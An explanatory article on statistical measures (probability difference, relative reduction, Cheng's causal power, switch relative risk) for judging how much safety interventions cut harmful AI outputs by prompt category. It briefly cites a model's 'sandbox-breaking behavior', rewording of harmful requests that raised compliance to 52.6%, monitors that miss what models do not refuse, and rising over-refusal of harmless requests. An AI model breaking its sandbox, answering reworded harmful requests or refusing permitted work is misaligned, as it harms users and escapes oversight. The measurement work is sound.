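# Measuring how much a safety intervention reduces harmful outputs across prompt categories

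## What is compared when a safety intervention is tested

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI system to reduce its harmful outputs. For a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt, the change may be extra training, a set of standing instructions or a filter that blocks certain requests. To test it, evaluators give the model the same prompts with and without the intervention and count the harmful replies each time. The two counts are hard to turn into a measure of effectiveness because models start from very different rates of harm on different kinds of prompt. A fall from 80% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 4% to 1%, but smaller as a proportion of the starting rate.

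### The parts of the test

Interventions differ mainly in where they act. Safety training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its replies. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation. An input filter sorts requests before they reach the model, and an output filter checks replies before they reach the user. Other methods act while the model is producing one piece of text (a token) after another. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) tested one of these, contrastive decoding. At each step, the program scores the possible next tokens by taking the model's own scores and subtracting α times the scores of a second, deliberately unsafe model. α sets the strength of the intervention, which is off at α = 0. Raising α to 1 cut the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but it also cut a quality score, on responses that had needed no correction,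 from 64.5 to nearly 0, so the harm rate alone is not enough to judge whether an intervention is worth having.

Products usually combine several interventions. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, therefore recommends testing the whole application as users encounter it, including the system prompt and guardrails. Sometimes a company sells one model with two levels of protection. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, and Fable adds stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. When a filter blocks a request, a different Claude model answers it, so the reply judged in the "with" condition comes from that model.

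Evaluators sort the prompts into categories by type of harm or style of request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. An average over all categories can hide a failure in one. For example, *SafeMath* (2026), a study of maths word problems with harmful content, reports that harmful vocabulary disappeared from the responses in several categories, while none of its interventions improved safety on bomb making. Evaluators have to set the categories before the test, because otherwise they could choose boundaries that make the results look better.

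A judge then labels each response harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and its mistakes can distort the comparison. Even when every label is correct, "not harmful" covers different kinds of response. *REINS* (2026) separates explicit refusals from other harmless answers, and both from outputs that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. This separation matters because a system can have a harm rate of zero when it has more or less stopped working. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guardrails that approve or deny requests under a policy. In one run, two guardrails let through none of 80 forbidden requests. One of them completed 71 of 80 lawful requests. The other completed ten, and it had blocked 58 of the forbidden requests only because it returned no usable decision.

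### The two-by-two table

The results for one category fit in a small table. In this hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a model 1,000 prompts that ask for hateful content, trying each prompt once in each condition.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| With the intervention | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The baseline harm rate, p0, is the share of responses in the upper row that are harmful, which is 200/1,000, or 20%. The treated harm rate, p1, is the same share in the lower row, 10%. Each category has its own p0 and p1. Some publications give the complement, a harmless rate or a safety score, which the reader has to subtract from 100% to get the harm rate.

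"Without" here means without this intervention but with everything else in place. When Anthropic tests Opus 5 with no system prompt, p0 is therefore the harm rate of a model that has already gone through safety training. Measuring what the training itself contributes would require something like the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic also mentions, which has no safeguards.

Because both rows come from the same prompts, the evaluator can also follow each prompt from one condition to the other. The same constructed data might break down like this:

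| | Harmful with it | Not harmful with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without the intervention | 70 | 130 |
| Not harmful without it | 30 | 770 |

Here 130 prompts stopped producing harm and 30 began to. The harm rates p0 and p1 would each have the same value if 100 had stopped and none had begun, so they show only the net change. *Same Operation, Different Permission* separates gains from losses for this reason. Statisticians use the same breakdown in McNemar's test to check whether a change could be due to chance. The test uses only the 160 prompts whose label changed. If the intervention had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split of 130 to 30 would be extremely improbable.

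### Why the comparison supports a causal claim, and what spoils it

The effect of an intervention on a prompt is the difference between how the model responds with the intervention and how it would have responded without it. Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient with and without a treatment at the same time, so they randomly assign patients to groups and compare the groups. Evaluators of language models can come closer to a direct comparison by clearing the conversation and sending the same text to the same model, changing only the intervention. Any difference in harm rates is then due to either the intervention or chance.

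Chance affects the results because models normally choose tokens with some randomness, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful answer on the next. Evaluators can remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) describes a test that did this and compared responses to each prompt before and after a change to the model's internal components. With the weaker of the two methods tested, the harm rate went from 10.48% to 10.36%. Evaluators can also keep the randomness and draw several responses per prompt, which is closer to what users get.

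A change in harmful outputs cannot be attributed to the intervention alone if something else also changed, most obviously the prompts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes 1,250 prompts and responses collected at Microsoft, 289 from GPT-4 and 961 from GPT-5.1. The two models received different prompts, and the paper states that the data do not support an unadjusted comparison between them. To compare models, Hu, Wei and Atluri gave six models the same 600 public prompts and applied McNemar's test.

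Comparing a new model version with an older one cannot isolate the effect of a safety intervention, because the two usually differ in many other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, and slightly worse on single requests, mainly about illegal substances. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons are still useful to someone choosing between models.

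The measurement method can also change. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Comparing p0 from an old card with p1 from a new one would therefore measure the effect of the update along with that of the intervention. Replacing the judge halfway through a test causes the same problem. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety fell from 75.9% under direct questioning to 68.6% when a surrounding program split each task among several model calls. That program also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the prompts it passed on, and the paper acknowledges that the drop may be a measurement artifact.

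A count of blocked requests doesn't measure p0 or p1. According to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the filters block fewer harmless requests. But the counts would also fall if more harmful requests were getting through.

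The Opus 5 card offers a real comparison that comes close to the ideal. Anthropic ran its tests on the model without a system prompt and again with the near-final system prompt of its consumer app. Converted from harmless or appropriate rates into failure rates, some of the results are these:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all areas | 3.66% | 1.46% |
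| Child safety, single requests | 0% | 0% |
| Child safety, long conversations | 14% | 1% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 0.72% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations | 31% | 10% |

The model's refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%. The system prompt probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison does not fully isolate its effect. The app runs Opus 5 only with "thinking" on, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies, while the figures without the system prompt average over thinking on and off. In the long conversations, another model plays the user from a written specification, so the wording probably differs between the two conditions. The self-harm figures for long conversations also have margins of error of ±9 percentage points.

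### Why some categories start higher than others

The left-hand column of the table runs from 0% to 31% for the same model, partly because of earlier training. Where a developer has already trained a model to refuse a kind of request, little harm remains for a later intervention to remove. On single child-safety requests, p0 was zero, so no system prompt could have shown a benefit. Training does not affect all categories equally. In the Microsoft corpus, with content filtering off and no system prompt, the models gave harmful responses to 7.3% of harmful prompts in the hate category, 8.3% in violence, 11.3% in self-harm and 24.9% in sexual content.

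Ambiguous prompts also raise the baseline rate of harmful outputs. A question about drug doses may come from someone trying to avoid an overdose, and a model answering for that purpose can give more detail than it should. Anthropic found this pattern in Opus 5's failures on illegal substances and disordered eating. Across several domains, the failures were concentrated in requests that users presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up, where the harmful intent was less obvious.

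The wording of a harmful request can affect how often a model answers it more than the subject does. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions that kept the intent and varied the phrasing. The model answered 1.9% of them in one version, 11.0% in another and 52.6% in the last. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight attempts succeeded, so these figures are higher than the share of single responses that would succeed. Two sets of prompts about the same harm can therefore have baselines that differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

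Some of the spread between categories may come from the grading. Anthropic grades long conversations with a separate rubric for each risk area and warns against comparing scores across areas. A baseline of 31% on self-harm and 14% on child safety therefore does not necessarily mean that the model behaves twice as badly on self-harm.

### A constructed example, and three things one might want to know

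Suppose an evaluator tests one intervention on three categories of 1,000 prompts each. All the numbers are hypothetical, and category B is the hate category from above.

| Category | p0 | p1 | Harmful responses per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 4% | 1% | 40, then 10 |
| B: hate | 20% | 10% | 200, then 100 |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 80% | 60% | 800, then 600 |

The category in which the intervention worked best depends on the measure. The difference between the two harm rates, the share of baseline harm that disappears, and the ratio of the odds of harm each rank the three categories differently, although all three are correctly calculated from the same six percentages. To choose among them, an evaluator has to decide what the number will be used for.

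The operator of a chatbot may want to count the harms averted, meaning the harmful replies that the intervention kept users from receiving. That total depends on the traffic as much as on the intervention, since even an excellent filter averts no harm in a category that users never ask about. Test sets do not reliably show how often users ask about each category. The Microsoft annotators wrote their prompts to cover every category and severity level, and the paper states that the corpus does not estimate how common harm is in natural use. To count harms averted on a real service, the operator needs category weights from another source.

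The engineer who built the filter wants instead to describe what it does when there is a harmful reply to stop. In category A, the model already answers 960 of the 1,000 prompts harmlessly, so the filter can prevent harm on only the other 40. It would be odd to call the filter weak there because earlier training had made most replies harmless. The engineer therefore wants a measure that doesn't depend on how often the model replied harmfully without the filter.

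Teams that test a chatbot before its release also care about prompts that no one has written yet. Goh and colleagues, for example, tested two government chatbots before their public release, with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones that they made by applying adversarial templates to the basic set. If the evaluator in the constructed example had to predict the intervention's effect on a fourth category, with a baseline harm rate of 40%, the table would not provide the answer. The evaluator would have to assume how the effect changes with the baseline, and that assumption would depend on whether the evaluator thinks in differences, shares or odds.

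## First view: count the harms averted

The simplest way to compare the harm rate with an intervention (p1) to the rate without it (p0) is to subtract. The probability difference, ΔP = p1 − p0, is negative when the intervention reduces harm. Medical researchers call it the risk difference and psychologists call it contingency. Its supporters want to know how much harm the intervention prevents, and ΔP measures this in harmful replies, which are easy to count.

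### From contingency to probabilistic contrast

Psychologists took up the measure to study how well people judge cause and effect. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, had people press one of two buttons on each of 60 trials and see which of two outcomes followed. The participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much control the choice of button had given them. To check the ratings, Jenkins and Ward needed a measure of the actual control. They took the probability of an outcome after one button, subtracted the probability of the same outcome after the other, and ignored the sign. If a and b are the counts of the two outcomes after the first button, and c and d the counts after the second, the calculation is:

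ΔP = |a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)| = |ad − bc| / ((a + b)(c + d))

In the hate category of the constructed example, a = 200 and b = 800 without the intervention, and c = 100 and d = 900 with it. The rate of harmful outputs falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a reduction of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

Raw counts can mislead when the two rows differ in size. Jenkins and Ward imagined 15 faces, ten with blue eyes and five with brown. Eight of the blue-eyed faces and four of the brown-eyed ones have blonde hair. Nine faces fit the idea that blue eyes go with blonde hair and brown eyes with brown hair, and six go against it. Yet the probability of blonde hair is 80% in both groups, so ΔP is zero.

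The participants' ratings followed the number of successful trials and had no relation to ΔP. An evaluator would make a similar mistake by citing the fact that 99% of replies in category A were harmless as proof that the intervention works, since 96% were harmless without it.

Cheng and Novick's *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (1990) turned the index into a theory of how people infer causes. The theory kept the sign, so a noticeably positive difference means a factor makes an outcome more likely, and a noticeably negative one means the factor is inhibitory, like a vaccine that lowers the chance of a disease. A successful safety intervention is an inhibitory factor in this sense.

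The size of the difference depends on which events go into the calculation. Cheng and Novick call these events the "focal set" in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction* (1992). Someone who asks what started a forest fire compares occasions when lightning struck the forest with occasions when it did not. Oxygen was present on all of them, so this set allows no comparison between occasions with and without oxygen, although records from a laboratory that sometimes excludes oxygen would. Likewise, a test with safety training present in both rows allows no comparison between results with and without that training.

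Choosing the right focal set also helps to rule out false causes. A barometer reading drops before a storm, so the drop and the storm have a positive contrast. If an observer looks separately at occasions when the atmospheric pressure fell and occasions when it did not, the contrast should disappear in both sets. Cheng and Novick therefore recommend holding other known causes constant when several may be acting.

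A prompt category can serve as a focal set. Its prompts all make the same kind of request, and the evaluator sends identical prompts in both conditions, so the other causes of a harmful reply are the same in each. Those causes still vary from prompt to prompt, which makes ΔP an average over the prompts in the category. Redrawing the category can change ΔP even when the intervention stays the same. In one of Cheng and Novick's diagrams, a factor has a contrast of 1 in one focal set and 0.67 in another, only because something else the effect requires is present more often in the first.

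### Three, ten and twenty points

In the constructed example, category C gains most from the intervention:

| Category | p0 | p1 | ΔP | Harms averted per 1,000 prompts | Prompts per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 4% | 1% | −3 points | 30 | 33 |
| B: hate | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 100 | 10 |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 200 | 5 |

The harms averted are ΔP multiplied by 1,000, with the sign reversed. This is a net figure, so the 100 in category B already subtracts the 30 prompts that began to produce harm. The last column is 1 divided by the absolute value of ΔP, a quantity doctors call the number needed to treat.

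The main argument for ΔP is that it measures consequences directly. A filter that cuts harmful replies from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 has halved them, but an operator deciding whether to pay for it also needs to know that it averts one harm per 10,000 prompts. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, cite research in which doctors' willingness to treat patients depended on the scale used to present the benefit. They also note that newspapers mostly report relative effects, which sound more sensational.

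Differences also let an operator compare the harmful replies averted with the unnecessary refusals added. With its system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave 22 fewer harmful replies per 1,000 single harmful requests and refused 3.8 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. On a service that receives 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, that would mean 380 more unnecessary refusals for every 22 harmful replies averted. This calculation attributes the whole difference to the system prompt, although it was not the only thing that changed in Anthropic's comparison. In relative terms, harmful replies fell by 60% and refusals rose fivefold, but an operator can't calculate from those figures alone how many extra refusals to expect for each harmful reply averted.

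ΔP is also collapsible, meaning that its overall value is a weighted average of its values within categories. The weights are just the categories' shares of the prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each category of the example, each has a weight of one third:

(3 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 11 points

Pooling all 3,000 prompts gives the same answer. Harmful replies fall from 1,040 to 710, or from 34.7% to 23.7%. The number of prompts per harm averted can't be averaged this way. The mean of the three values in the table's last column is about 16, but the correct figure for the pooled prompts is about nine. Ratios of harm rates are also collapsible, but only with weights that depend on each category's baseline harm, and odds ratios are not collapsible.

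Because averted harms can be summed, an evaluator can also weight some more heavily than others. If one harmful reply about weapons were ten times as bad as one in category C, the 30 averted in A would matter more than the 200 averted in C.

Finally, ΔP is defined even when a cell in the table is zero. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5's failure rate fell from 0.72% to zero, so ΔP is −0.72 percentage points. On single child-safety requests, both rates were zero, so ΔP is zero. An evaluator can include both categories in an average without adding the small artificial counts that people sometimes use to keep an odds ratio finite.

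### Carrying a result to other prompts

Colnet and colleagues give another reason to use the difference. They show that researchers can sometimes generalize it from one population to another with less information than other measures require. They study clinical trials, but evaluators face the same problem when they test an intervention on one set of prompts and want to know its effect on another.

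They describe each patient by a list of characteristics, or covariates. For a prompt, these might be its subject, language and wording. Let b(X) be the risk without treatment for patients with characteristics X, and let m(X) be the amount that the treatment adds to it or takes away. The risk with treatment is then b(X) + m(X). Subtracting the first risk from the second leaves m(X), so the average difference in a population is the average of m(X), and the baseline has dropped out. The ratio of the two average risks is

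1 + (average of m(X)) / (average of b(X))

and the baseline is still in it. To work out the ratio for a new population, researchers need to know about every characteristic that affects the baseline and is more or less common there. To work out the difference, they need only the characteristics that affect m(X) and are more or less common there.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of six covariates. All six affected the baseline, three affected the size of the treatment effect, and four had different distributions in the two populations. Only two both affected the treatment effect and differed between the populations. Adjusting for those two was enough to recover the difference in the new population, while the other measures required adjusting for all four covariates whose distributions differed. The simulated outcome was continuous, though, not a yes-or-no event like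 a harmful reply.

The result rests on two main assumptions. The first, overlap, is that every kind of patient in the new population was also eligible for the original trial. The second is that patients with the same relevant characteristics have the same treatment effect in both populations, though their baseline risks may differ.

If these assumptions hold for the constructed example, an evaluator can apply the test results to a different mix of prompts. Suppose a live service's prompts in the three categories are 90% A, 9% B and 1% C. The expected reduction is 0.90 × 3 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 3.8 points, or 38 harms averted per 1,000 prompts. Category A accounts for 27 of the 38, even though it has the smallest ΔP.

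Both assumptions are hard to meet for language models. Overlap fails for untested kinds of prompts, so the method cannot predict the effect in a fourth category with a baseline of 40%. The assumption of equal effects fails if the evaluator has sorted prompts by subject and the live prompts differ from the test prompts in some other way that matters. Wording is a likely example, because it changed the baseline so much in Karne's experiment. If users phrased hateful requests in a way that produced harm only 2% of the time, the intervention could not reduce that rate by 10 points.

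### Where the difference misleads

The same limit applies to category A in the example. Its baseline is only 4%, so no intervention can remove 10 points there. Even a perfect one would avert only 40 harms per 1,000 prompts, less than half the number the actual intervention averted in B. ΔP can therefore be equal across all three categories only if the intervention removes at most 4 points in B and C. A ranking of categories by ΔP depends partly on how much harm there was to remove.

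Cheng and Novick had described the same dependence in 1992 for factors that make an outcome more likely. If other causes already produce the outcome most of the time, a further cause will have a small contrast. This applies to a safety intervention if the evaluator counts harmless replies as the outcome, a choice that doesn't change the size of ΔP. In category A, earlier safety training is one of the other causes of harmless replies.

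Colnet and colleagues acknowledge the limit. They prove that, among collapsible measures, only the difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within groups and in the whole population. But for outcomes with a minimum and a maximum, the proof covers only baselines that leave room for the effect. In their medical example, a treatment for high blood pressure reduced strokes over five years from 200 to 120 per 1,000 patients at moderate risk, a difference of 80, and from 15 to 9 per 1,000 patients at mild risk, a difference of 6. A doctor who used the first difference to predict the second group's result would predict a negative number of strokes. The ratio of the risks is 0.6 in both groups. Colnet and colleagues show that when a collapsible measure is constant like this, researchers can apply it unchanged to a new population if their assumptions hold.

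They use Russian roulette to explain how such a pattern can arise. In an imaginary trial, some people play once, others don't play, and researchers count deaths over the next 28 days. The game kills one player in six, but it adds to the death count only when that player would otherwise have survived. If nobody would have died anyway, the game raises the death rate by 16.7 percentage points. If 60% would have died anyway, it raises the rate by only 6.7 points. The gun is equally dangerous in both cases, and the players' survival rate is always five sixths of what it would have been without the game. For a treatment that can only help, the corresponding measure is the risk ratio, which within each group depends on how often the treatment saves someone who would otherwise have been harmed.

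A filter that blocks some harmful replies and never causes new ones is a treatment of this second kind. If it blocks a certain fraction of them, it removes more percentage points when the baseline harm rate is higher. Every covariate that affects b(X) then also affects m(X), so the difference no longer needs fewer covariates than other measures. Colnet and colleagues make the same point about the roulette example. Their result is therefore a weak reason to prefer ΔP for safety interventions, because a filter seems unlikely to remove the same number of percentage points from very different baselines.

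A further problem arises when there was no harm to begin with. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, imagines a trial of a headache drug in which nobody has a headache, either in the group that takes the drug or in the group that takes a placebo. The difference is zero, and an assistant concludes that the drug doesn't work. The trial has in fact provided no evidence either way, and the same is true of the zero for Opus 5 on single child-safety requests. (Measures that divide by the baseline have no value here, which at least avoids the false impression.)

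One remedy is to choose a better focal set. Cheng describes an earlier proposal, which she developed with Keith Holyoak, that people judging whether something prevents an effect prefer to look at cases where a cause of that effect is known to be present. An evaluator could likewise test a child-safety filter only on prompts that the model is known to answer harmfully. That would show whether the filter can stop harm, but the resulting ΔP would no longer describe the original set of prompts.

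Supporters of ΔP can accept all of this and still keep the measure, because they use it to report what happened in a particular setting. A filter that had no harmful replies to stop averted no harm there, and an operator deciding whether to run it on those prompts needs to know that. Cheng compares observed differences to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature, and causal powers to the theory of moving particles that explains the law. Within its conditions, the law is useful even to someone with no interest in the particles, and an operator can use ΔP in the same way as long as the prompts stay much the same. An engineer who wants to know how well the filter works when there is something to stop has to compare the harm averted with the harm that would otherwise have occurred.

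## Second view: measure the share of harm prevented

The relative reduction, (p0 − p1)/p0, is the harm prevented divided by the harm that would have occurred without the intervention. Under certain assumptions, it equals the probability that the intervention stops a harmful reply that would otherwise have occurred. Cheng (1997) calls this probability the intervention's preventive causal power.

### From background causes to a formula

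Cheng divides the causes of an event into the one under test and everything else, which she treats as a single background cause. For a harmful reply, the background includes the wording of the prompt, the effects of earlier training and the random choice of tokens. Without the intervention, the background alone determines whether a reply is harmful. The baseline harm rate, p0, is how often the background is present multiplied by how often it produces harm when present. The evaluator doesn't need to know either frequency, because the test measures p0 directly.

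With the intervention in place, a harmful reply requires two things. The background has to produce harm, which happens with probability p0, and the intervention has to fail to stop it, which happens with probability 1 − p, where p is its preventive power. If the two are independent, their probabilities multiply:

p1 = p0 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (p0 − p1) / p0

For the constructed example, the results are:

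| Category | p0 | p1 | ΔP | Preventive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons | 4% | 1% | −3 points | 75% |
| B: hate | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 50% |
| C: adversarially worded requests | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 25% |

Category A, which ranked last by ΔP, ranks first by share of harm prevented. The intervention stopped three of every four harmful replies there, but only one in four in category C. Since ΔP is −p × p0, its size equals the power p only when the baseline p0 is 100%, and is smaller at any lower baseline. Cheng therefore describes ΔP as a conservative estimate of power.

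The order also reverses in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 in long conversations. With the system prompt, failures fell from 14% to 1% on child safety and from 31% to 10% on self-harm. Self-harm failures fell by more percentage points (21 against 13), but child safety failures fell by a larger share (93% against 68%). The ranking by share is uncertain because the self-harm rates have margins of error of nine points. Even if the baseline were exactly 31%, an error of up to nine points in the rate with the prompt means the reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 97%.

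Chance has a larger effect on the share when the baseline is low. The 75% in category A is calculated from 40 harmful replies, while the 25% in C is calculated from 800. If the intervention never caused a harmful reply, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points in A and 1.5 in C.

The share of harm prevented across a whole test also depends on the mix of prompts. Over all 3,000 prompts in the example, the intervention removed 330 of 1,040 harmful replies, or 32%. This is lower than the simple average of the three categories, 50%, because the overall share correctly weights each category by its baseline harm, and C accounts for 800 of the 1,040 harmful replies. On the live service from the previous section, with 90% of prompts in A, 9% in B and 1% in C, the same percentage reduction in each category would prevent 61% of the harm overall. An evaluator who publishes only the overall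 share should therefore say which mix of prompts it is based on.

The derivation also needs the background causes to occur equally often in both conditions, as they do when the evaluator sends identical prompts.

### When there is nothing to prevent

When the baseline p0 is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. No other calculation can recover p, because p1 = p0 × (1 − p) is then zero for every value of p, so a perfect filter and a useless one would produce the same data.

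This is the problem with the headache trial in which nobody had a headache. The assistant's mistake follows from a rule described by Buehner et al. (2003), that under ΔP a candidate cause counts as noncausal if its contrast is not noticeably different from zero. In Cheng's theory, that conclusion is justified only when the baseline is above zero. A drug has a power of zero if 30% of people get headaches with or without it, but its power is undefined if nobody in the trial gets headaches. Wu and Cheng (1999), in *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association*, describe a tacit principle of experimental design that a preventive cause can be tested only if the effect sometimes occurs without it.

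Both rates were zero for Opus 5 on single child-safety requests, so an evaluator should report that the test could not measure what share of harm the system prompt prevented. Entering 0% would make the system prompt look useless, and entering 100% would credit it with preventing harm that earlier training had already removed. Leaving the category out of an average without saying so would also mislead readers, who might assume the average covered it.

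When the baseline is just above zero, the relative reduction can be calculated but is unreliable. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, failures fell from 0.72% to zero, a relative reduction of 100%. If an evaluator had found only three harmful replies at baseline, an intervention with a 50% chance of stopping each one would still stop all three one time in eight.

### Side effects need a different denominator

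Safety interventions can also increase unwanted behavior, such as refusing harmless requests. The share prevented can't describe an increase, so Cheng derives a second formula for causes that produce an effect.

Let r0 be the refusal rate on harmless requests without the intervention, r1 the rate with it, and g the probability that the intervention produces a refusal by itself. The model answers only if neither the background nor the intervention produces a refusal. If the two act independently:

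1 − r1 = (1 − r0) × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives the generative causal power:

g = (r1 − r0) / (1 − r0)

The denominator is the share of requests that the model would otherwise have answered, since only those can become new refusals. With the system prompt, Opus 5's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The generative power is 0.38/99.91, or 0.38%, which is almost the same as the 0.38-point difference because the model had been answering nearly everything. The two measures differ more when refusals are already common. If a model refused 40% of harmless questions about medication and a new filter raised that to 55%, the difference would be 15 points, but the generative power would be 25% because the filter would have blocked a quarter of the questions the model had still been answering.

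This formula fails at the opposite end of the scale. Cheng describes an allergy test in which her doctor scratched her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every scratch, even where the doctor had applied no food, so the doctor couldn't learn anything about the foods from the test. Similarly, if a model already refuses every harmless question in a category, we can't tell whether a new filter would cause refusals.

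A hidden cause that prevents refusals is another difficulty. For example, earlier training might have taught a model to answer some harmless requests even when the system prompt pushes it towards refusal. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, shows that the generative power can't be recovered from the observed rates if there is an unobserved preventer. Cheng and Novick, in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, add that the formula still gives a conservative estimate. For a side effect such as refusing harmless requests, though, a conservative estimate makes the intervention look less intrusive than it is.

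### Insects, polio and the choice of what to count

Other fields reached the same formulas earlier. Huitfeldt (2023), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces them to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture who in 1925 proposed a way to measure the effect of insect sprays. Some insects die without spray, so the raw death rate overstates the spray's effect. If 20 of every 100 insects die unsprayed and 60 of every 100 die sprayed, the spray killed 40 of the 80 that would have lived, or 50%. This is the formula for generative power, with death as the outcome. C. I. Bliss extended the idea in 1939 to exposures that make an outcome less common.

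Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, brought this reasoning into medical statistics in 1958 with an article called *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* She used the polio vaccine as her example of a benefit. If the vaccine never causes polio, the relative fall in cases is the proportion of would-be cases it prevents. The relative rise in people without polio doesn't measure that proportion, since most of them would have stayed well anyway. For her example of a harm, smoking, she compared survival rates instead, because smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have survived.

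Predictions differ depending on whether the ratio is calculated for harmful or harmless replies. In category C, harmful replies fell from 80% to 60%, a ratio of 0.75, while harmless replies rose from 20% to 40%, a ratio of 2. If an evaluator applies these ratios to a category with a baseline harm rate of 40%, the first gives a predicted harm rate of 30%. The second gives an impossible result, because doubling the 60% of replies that were harmless yields 120%.

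The same mistake can make a side effect look far worse than it is. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2022), which reuses Sheps's title, discusses an Israeli study that found 3.2 times the usual risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. A doctor whose patient already had an unusually high risk of 1% might multiply and predict 3.2%. If the doctor instead used the ratio of people without myocarditis, 0.999973, the prediction would be 1.0027%. Opus 5's refusals of harmless requests rose about fivefold with the system prompt. For a subject on which the model already refused 20% of harmless requests, multiplying by that figure would predict a refusal rate of 104%, while generative power gives 20.3%.

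An evaluator may not know in advance whether an intervention will raise or lower the rate of an outcome. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend the switch relative risk, a measure from earlier statistical work that changes its denominator with the direction of the effect. They write it as θ:

- if the rate falls, θ = p1/p0 − 1
- if the rate rises, θ = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)
- if the rate stays the same, θ = 0

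θ ranges from −1, when the intervention prevents every case of the outcome, to 1, when it produces the outcome wherever it was absent. It is −0.75, −0.50 and −0.25 for harm in categories A, B and C, and about 0.004 for Opus 5's refusals. Apart from the sign, these values are Cheng's preventive and generative powers. When a baseline of zero leaves nothing to measure, the third line returns a misleading 0, so an evaluator who uses θ should still report such cases.

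### When the share stays the same

An engineer would like to measure a filter's effect once and apply the result to prompts with different baseline rates of harm. Huitfeldt and colleagues set out conditions under which this works. In their model, each patient either has or lacks a "switch" that lets the treatment take effect. For example, penicillin can prevent rheumatic fever in people with a bacterial throat infection. Suppose it always does so when the strain is susceptible and never does otherwise. The switch is then having a susceptible strain. If 60% of patients in every hospital have such a strain, penicillin prevents 60% of rheumatic fever cases in every hospital, whether the disease is common or rare there.

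Suppose a filter stops every harmful reply to plainly worded requests but none to disguised ones. Its relative reduction in harmful replies will be the same in two categories if three conditions hold.

The first is that the switch is equally common in both. This is probably false in the constructed example, because category C consists of adversarially worded requests and its power is only a third of A's. An evaluator could measure power separately for plain and disguised requests, then calculate the result for any mix of the two. Huitfeldt and colleagues likewise recommend identifying whatever predicts the switch in patients and estimating the effect separately for each group.

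The second condition is that the switch is unrelated to the baseline. Suppose a category contains 500 plain and 500 disguised requests, and the model answers 20% of each harmfully. The filter stops the 100 harmful replies to plain requests, which is 50% of the total. Now suppose earlier training has taught the model to refuse more plain requests, so it answers 10% of them harmfully and 30% of the disguised ones. The requests are the same and there are still 200 harmful replies, but the filter stops only 50, or 25%. Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* takes its title from this kind of overlap. Where it exists, a power measured on a poorly trained model will be too high for a well-trained one.

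The third condition, which Huitfeldt and colleagues call monotonicity, is that the intervention never makes a harmless reply harmful. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but say the measure can stay roughly stable if only a few people react in the opposite way.

Another possible switch would make rheumatic fever certain in some patients unless they took penicillin. If those patients accounted for the whole effect, the stable measure would instead be the ratio between the shares of treated and untreated people who don't get the disease. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this implausible, because it would mean these patients' immune systems could never clear the infection on their own.

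Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that evolution explains why such switches are rare. Almost none of our ancestors took penicillin, so a gene that causes an allergic reaction to it made no difference to them and could persist. A gene that prevented all allergic reactions in anyone not taking penicillin would have helped everybody and spread to the whole population. People who differ in their response to penicillin today are therefore more likely to differ in the first kind of gene. Huitfeldt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the bacteria, but they limit the argument to treatments that were nearly always absent, or nearly always present, in the past. It gives no reason to expect a stable measure for the effect of sex, for instance, since everyone descends from both men and women.

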